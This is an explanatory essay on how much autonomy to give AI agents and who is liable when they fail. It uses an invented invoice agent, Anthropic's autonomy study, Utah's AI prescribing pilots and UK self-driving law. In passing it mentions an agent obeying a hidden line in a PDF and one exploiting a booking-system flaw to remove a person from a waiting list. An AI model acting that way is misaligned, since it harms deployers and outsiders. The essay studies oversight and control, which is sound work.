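A model fault is the hardest to prove, because the model might answer correctly the next time. The company could run the same invoice 100 times through each version. If the old version made no errors and the new one made seven, the update probably caused the problem. A supplier that had promised no particular accuracy may still owe nothing. The supplier could also correctly point out that the company could have compared the two amounts in ordinary code.

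The company has its best claim if the platform failed, because the operator was responsible for enforcing an approval decision. Even then, the 3,600-euro cap would leave the company 558 euros short. The company would also need its own copy of the clerk's rejection, because otherwise the evidence would come from the operator it is claiming against.

The company chose the over-broad permission and would struggle to blame anyone else. The case is different if the tool could only read orders when the company approved it and a later update let it edit them. The operator might then have to share the loss if the contract required it to give notice of such changes and it did not. The outcome would depend on whether the update came after the approval, which is one reason to record tool versions.

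A user gave the careless instruction, but the company would normally bear the cost of an employee's honest mistake. The head of accounts should also explain why clerks were allowed to waive the comparison. If the user had been a customer instead of an employee, the company would have to check its contract with that customer.

Losses often have more than one of these causes. The hidden line in the PDF worked because the model followed it and because the order database accepted the change. The company can't repair the model's weakness, and the developer can't set the database's permissions, so each can fairly say the other is partly responsible. With 4,158 euros at stake, neither is likely to pay a lawyer to settle the dispute.

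## Change autonomy and responsibility as capability grows

In December 2026, the invoice agent's developer releases a model that reads scanned invoices more accurately, and the head of accounts asks to raise the agent's payment limit from 5,000 to 20,000 euros. (The request and figures are invented.) The request sounds reasonable because companies give more responsibility to clerks whose work improves.

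But the new model raises only the agent's capability (what it can do). The agent's permission (what the company's systems let it do) stays at 5,000 euros. Its demonstrated safety (what tests and records show it can do without causing harm) falls, because the company's records are all of the old model.

Suppose the new model cuts wrong payments from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, and each wrong payment can lose the full limit. With the limit at 5,000 euros, the most the company could lose per 1,000 payments falls from 10,000 euros to 5,000. If the company also raises the limit to 20,000 euros, it could lose up to 20,000 euros per 1,000 payments, twice as much as with the old model and limit.

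A more capable agent can also do harm in new ways. The agent that removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list could do so only because it found a flaw in the booking system. Skill at a task is also weak evidence of restraint. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that evidence of an agent's analytical competence should not count as evidence that it can safely act alone. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, strong models could follow a notice that they had lost permission, but most rarely checked for themselves whether they still had it.

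### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a widely used scale for AI agents that defines each level by the role it leaves to the user. The right-hand column applies this scale to the invoice agent.

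| Level | User's role | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk asks the agent to find order 4471 |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | The clerk and the agent divide a batch of invoices between them |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent works through overdue invoices and asks which suppliers matter most |
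| 4 | Approver: decides only in specified risky cases | The agent pays up to 5,000 euros and asks about anything larger |
| 5 | Observer: monitors | The agent pays everything, and the clerk watches |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The agent's model, tools and working environment are the same at every level of autonomy. At level 1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. By level 3, it plans and carries out the research, and the user can comment on the work or pause it but can't take it over.

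Autonomy scales can be confusing when they use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale, which describes the user's role, with one by Morris and colleagues, which describes the AI's. Level 2 of Morris's scale uses "consultant" for a fairly passive AI, while level 3 of Feng's uses it for a person advising an AI that leads the work. A contract that specifies "level 3 autonomy" should therefore name the scale.

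A single autonomy level also can't describe a whole agent. The invoice agent reads mail without asking anyone, asks before making large payments, and is never allowed to change bank details. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) therefore assigns a trust level to each skill. At the lowest level, the agent may only draft actions. At the second, it needs approval for each action. At the third, it acts alone with spot checks, and at the highest, it acts freely and is audited afterwards. A sales agent could have the highest level for assessing potential customers and the lowest for drafting contract terms.

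Even a separate level for each skill doesn't measure the possible harm. Under the head of accounts' proposal, the agent would stay at level 4 for payments because a clerk would still approve the largest ones, but it could lose four times as much on a single payment. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) offers a six-level scale for coding work and warns against treating a high level as a status symbol. He would choose a level based on how much damage a mistake could do, how easily someone could undo it and what evidence would reveal it.

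### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.)

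Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruptions aren't good evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention, but the figures don't show how often they stopped something dangerous.

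The study also found that people were giving Claude longer tasks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from at least about 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

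Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This may be true of their ability to finish tasks, but that ability is weak evidence that more autonomy would be safe. One figure Anthropic cites is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That estimate is for a 50% success rate, which few companies would accept for unsupervised work, and it comes from tests without real consequences. Anthropic cautions that the estimate isn't directly comparable with its own data.

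The study can't show whether automatic approval caused more or less harm, because it didn't compare the outcomes of similar tasks with and without it. It also doesn't establish that experience changes how people behave. Users who distrusted Claude may have left before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have had harder work that needed more corrections. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may reflect people finding the setting. The data predate the switch to automated review as the default and come from one company's coding product, where users can run code to see whether it works. Checking a payment or a diagnosis may take much more effort.

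Anthropic also looked at 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, again using Claude to classify them. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 73%, but that figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none.

### An expansion gate for the 20,000-euro limit

An expansion gate is a set of conditions that a company must meet before it gives an agent more access or autonomy. OpenAI advises documenting how the expanded agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. It also recommends practising incident response before granting broad autonomy.

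The company should first ask what it would gain from a higher limit. Suppose 45 of the 60 monthly invoices above 5,000 euros are for 20,000 or less. At 33 seconds per approval, raising the limit to 20,000 euros would save a clerk about 25 minutes a month. Suppliers would also get paid sooner when the clerk is away. If the clerk spends ten minutes on each invoice because they phone the supplier, the change would save seven and a half hours a month, but the company would lose the calls, which can catch a forgery that the agent can't.

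If the company still wants to go ahead, its gate might look like this.

| Condition | Requirement for the higher limit |
|---|---|
| Evidence from real work | For six months, the agent records its decision on each of these invoices before the clerk decides; it never chooses to pay one that the clerk rightly refuses |
| Evidence from attacks | In a copy of the system, the safeguards stop a new set of forged invoices between 5,000 and 20,000 euros |
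| New worst case | 20,000 euros on one payment; the daily cap stays at 200,000 euros |
| Monitoring | For the first three months, a clerk checks every payment above 5,000 euros on the day it leaves |
| Approver | The security manager, in writing; the head of accounts may ask but not approve |
| Going back | The payment system restores the old limit automatically after any of the events listed below |
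| Expiry | The higher limit ends after six months unless the security manager renews it |

The clerk shouldn't see the agent's decision before making their own, because people tend to agree with a suggestion in front of them.

Six months would give 270 invoices. If none has an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1% on the error rate. At that rate, a year of 540 such invoices would include six wrong payments, worth up to 120,000 euros in total. The real rate may be far lower, but that is a lot of uncertainty to accept to save 25 minutes a month.

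The company could get a tighter bound by replaying two years of old invoices in a copy of the system. If the agent handles all 1,080 correctly, the bound drops to about 0.28%, or one and a half wrong payments a year. But old invoices are mostly genuine, so they test how well the agent reads and matches invoices, not how well the safeguards resist a forger. The company has to test that separately with the forged invoices. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes a similar point about sandboxes, and would require a company to state in advance when evidence from one environment applies in another.

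The daily cap still limits worst-case losses to 200,000 euros, but a thief could now reach it with ten payments instead of forty, which leaves fewer chances to notice. The platform operator's liability is capped at 3,600 euros, so if the operator is at fault for one wrong payment, the largest uncovered loss rises from 1,400 to 16,400 euros. The larger payments will also use up more of the daily cap, so someone will probably ask to raise that too, and that request should go through its own gate.

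A smaller expansion would be better. The company could apply the 20,000-euro limit only to suppliers it has paid at least twelve times in the past year, into the same bank account. Ordinary code would check both conditions and compare the invoice with the order. Most wrong payments would then go to a firm the company knows, which would probably return the money. The clerk would still handle the riskier cases, such as a new supplier or a changed account.

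### Going back to the old limit

Reducing an agent's autonomy should be easier than increasing it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an agent gain autonomy in a skill only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but lose it automatically when quality drops. Lowering the limit needlessly gives a clerk a few more invoices to approve, but leaving it too high until managers can meet may lose the company 20,000 euros.

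For the invoice agent, any of these events could restore the 5,000-euro limit:

- the model, the harness or the payment tool changes version;
- someone confirms a wrong payment above 5,000 euros;
- the clerk misses a day of checks during the first three months;
- the weekly test alarm fails to sound.

None of these requires proof that the agent has become unsafe, and three mean only that the evidence no longer applies or that nobody is monitoring the agent properly. *Soei* (2026), a design for supervising coding agents, would also reduce an agent's autonomy if a model upgrade caused a measure of its work to cross a threshold. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) goes further and would let an agent keep its access only while it meets its trust requirements.

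The limit could flip back and forth if one good week were enough to restore it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cool-down period. The invoice company might wait 30 days and repeat the forgery tests before raising the limit again. The agent must also be unable to change its own limit. In *The Agentic Company OS*, no AI agent can write to the fields that store trust levels, and each change leaves an entry in the version history that an auditor can check.

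These designs are mostly proposals, with little evidence yet of how well they work in practice. A company can still test whether its own system enforces the rule. In a copy of the system, the security team changes the model version and then submits a payment of 5,001 euros. If the payment goes through without a clerk's approval, the system does not enforce the rule.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

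Utah is trying a staged approach in medicine, where mistakes can injure people. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts one year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

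An earlier pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. The last two rows of the table use the rule of three, assuming that reviewers find no problems in any case they review.

| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
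|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews after issue | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | A weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Upper bound on the error rate after the first stage | 3% | 1.2% |
| Upper bound after both stages | 0.6% | 0.24% |

Even if the first stage finds no serious mistakes, Nolla's system could therefore still make one with three patients in every 100. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, since a physician still reviews each case in the second stage and most mistakes with a cream do limited harm. Such a result would be poor evidence for letting the system prescribe heart drugs.

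Even 500 clean cases provide little evidence about rare harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of no such case among 500 would be 0.999^500, or about 61%. A single bad case among the 500 would raise the upper bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%, so the state should decide beforehand whether one bad case is enough to send the pilot back a stage.

These bounds also assume that the reviewing physician catches every mistake and that the system doesn't change. If a patient forgets to mention another drug, a physician who reads the patient's answers will miss it, just as the AI did. Doctronic must therefore also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of.

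The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) says that Doctronic's system must show consistent safety, as well as reach the required number of patients, before it moves to the second stage. The agreement's benchmarks include how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. The people running the pilot must therefore decide what rate is good enough after seeing the result, when everyone involved may be keen to continue.

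In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, and noted that it could change or cancel the pilot if the system failed to meet safety benchmarks. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about severity, but if some of the incidents count as errors, the 1.2% bound doesn't apply, because it assumes a first stage with no errors.

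The pilots keep the range of permitted drugs fixed and only loosen the review. The invoice company would also be wise to change one thing at a time. If it raised the limit, switched to the new model and dropped the daily checks in the same week, it would struggle to find the cause of any problem that followed.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

As an agent needs fewer approvals, it makes more decisions on its own that someone may later have to answer for. Two ideas from philosophy and social science help in judging who that should be.

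In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know enough to predict what it will do. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully control or predict it. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility no longer cover some of what the machines do.

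*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the opposite danger, that a person can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A 2018 crash in Arizona illustrates Elish's concern. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a job that required watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

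**Responsibility could stay with the deployer,** as OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argue. There would then always be an organisation that must answer for the agent's actions, even those nobody could have predicted, and the deployer would have a reason to set sensible limits. But the deployer may be blamed for a model it can't inspect, and may in turn blame a clerk. That would be especially unfair if an automated reviewer approved the payment and the clerk never saw it. The deployer should answer to outsiders, and hold a clerk responsible only for decisions the clerk had the information, time and authority to make.

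**Responsibility could rest with whoever controls the decision.** When Claude Code asked before every command, the user made the final decision, even if carelessly. In auto mode, a reviewer makes it. Anthropic builds and updates that reviewer, and chose to make it the default. On this view, much of the responsibility for a wrongly allowed action moves to Anthropic. OpenAI accepts a limited version of this principle, writing that responsibility for a service's security often shifts to whoever operates the platform.

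This position avoids the moral crumple zone better than the first. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people missed most of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, so clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the user was in control. However, after an accident, a developer could cite advice like Anthropic's that people should review high-stakes changes themselves, and argue that the user should have been watching.

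The developer can't predict any single action by the agent either, as Matthias would object, but with millions of sessions it can estimate how often its reviewer fails. Insurers similarly set prices for house fires without predicting individual ones. The harder problem is that control is usually divided. The developer can't know that a particular deployer has connected the reviewer to a payment system with no daily cap, and the deployer can usually switch the reviewer off.

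### Where the law sets the transfer point

A legislature can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance when responsibility moves. The UK did this for self-driving cars in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and name a company responsible for how it drives. The aim is for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

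While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. They must still stay fit to drive and take over when the car signals them to. The car must allow enough time for this, and the immunity ends when that time runs out. An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. The insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to wait for the companies to resolve their dispute.

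The Act narrows the responsibility gap by naming a responsible company before anything goes wrong, and its immunity protects the driver from being blamed for failures they had little control over. The weak point is the handover to the driver, because someone who has been reading for an hour may take over badly even with fair warning.

Coding agents also hand control back to people. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, returns decisions to the user after its reviewer repeatedly blocks the agent's actions. No law sets how much time or information the user must get at that point, or who is responsible for a mistake made just afterwards. An agent could at least give the user a summary of what the reviewer blocked and why. Unlike a car on a motorway, it could also wait as long as necessary.

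The model would be hard to apply to agents in general, but it would suit narrow tasks better. A regulator can authorise a car to drive itself on motorways, whereas a coding agent may edit a website and a customer database on the same day. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is close to this model, since it limits the AI to listed drugs, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and preserves patients' rights to sue. A similar authorisation for invoice agents might cover payments to known suppliers up to a fixed amount, though someone would first have to define what a careful and competent clerk does.

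In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

A rule like this would close much of the responsibility gap for outsiders. For example, the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list might have a claim against the model's developer without showing that anyone could have foreseen the cancellation, though the loss might be too small to justify suing. The rule would probably help the invoice company less, because the company chose to use the agent and so may not count as a third party.

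The main argument against making developers bear the whole loss is that they could pay for a deployer's carelessness. A company would have less reason to limit its agent's credentials or heed warnings, and developers might respond by restricting what customers can connect. A fairer version would let the injured person claim from the developer, and let the developer recover a share from a careless deployer.

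No single position works for every loss. The 2018 UK law suggests a good way to combine them: an insured, easily identified party first pays the outsider, and the companies then divide the cost according to what each controlled. For agents, the deployer should probably pay first, since the outsider may never learn which model was involved. Developers should bear more of the cost as their reviewers take over more of the approvals.

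### Low-risk tasks or automated approval by default

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They also tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. Anthropic has since made automated approval the default for many users.

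The two approaches overlap more than they seem to. The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures, and an automated reviewer could be part of that. But a default setting applies to whatever the user has connected, without anyone first confirming that the task is low-risk, so a coding agent in auto mode may be able to reach a live database.

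Anthropic compares its automated reviewer with people who click through prompts, and the reviewer does well by that standard. The agencies instead ask whether an organisation should use an agent at all, and suggest considering alternatives such as dropping a low-value process. An automated reviewer could be much better than a tired programmer and still not be safe enough to approve payments to suppliers.

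The best test of Anthropic's comparison would randomly assign users to automated or manual approval and count serious harm in all their sessions, not only the flagged ones. Suppose, for illustration, that serious harm occurs in one manually approved session in 10,000 and that automated review halves that rate. Researchers would need about 470,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a large developer or platform has that many sessions, but such a trial is feasible, since a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000. Outside researchers should check how the developer identifies harm, including harm to people who never used the product.

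Answering the agencies' question requires evidence about the absolute rate of harm in each kind of work. To show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a serious loss in fewer than one task in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a serious loss. The invoice agent would take 15 months to handle that many, and its model would probably change before then. Companies with similar agents could pool their results if they used the same model and similar limits. The tests would have to include attackers who adapt to the defences, because a year without a serious loss may only mean that nobody has tried to attack the agent.

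The agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks would look too strict if automated approval caused less harm in a randomised comparison and the pooled rate of harm for payments and customer records stayed below a limit the agencies had set beforehand. If the benefit disappeared outside coding, or adaptive attackers regularly got past the automated reviewer, developers should make automated approval the default only for actions that users can undo.
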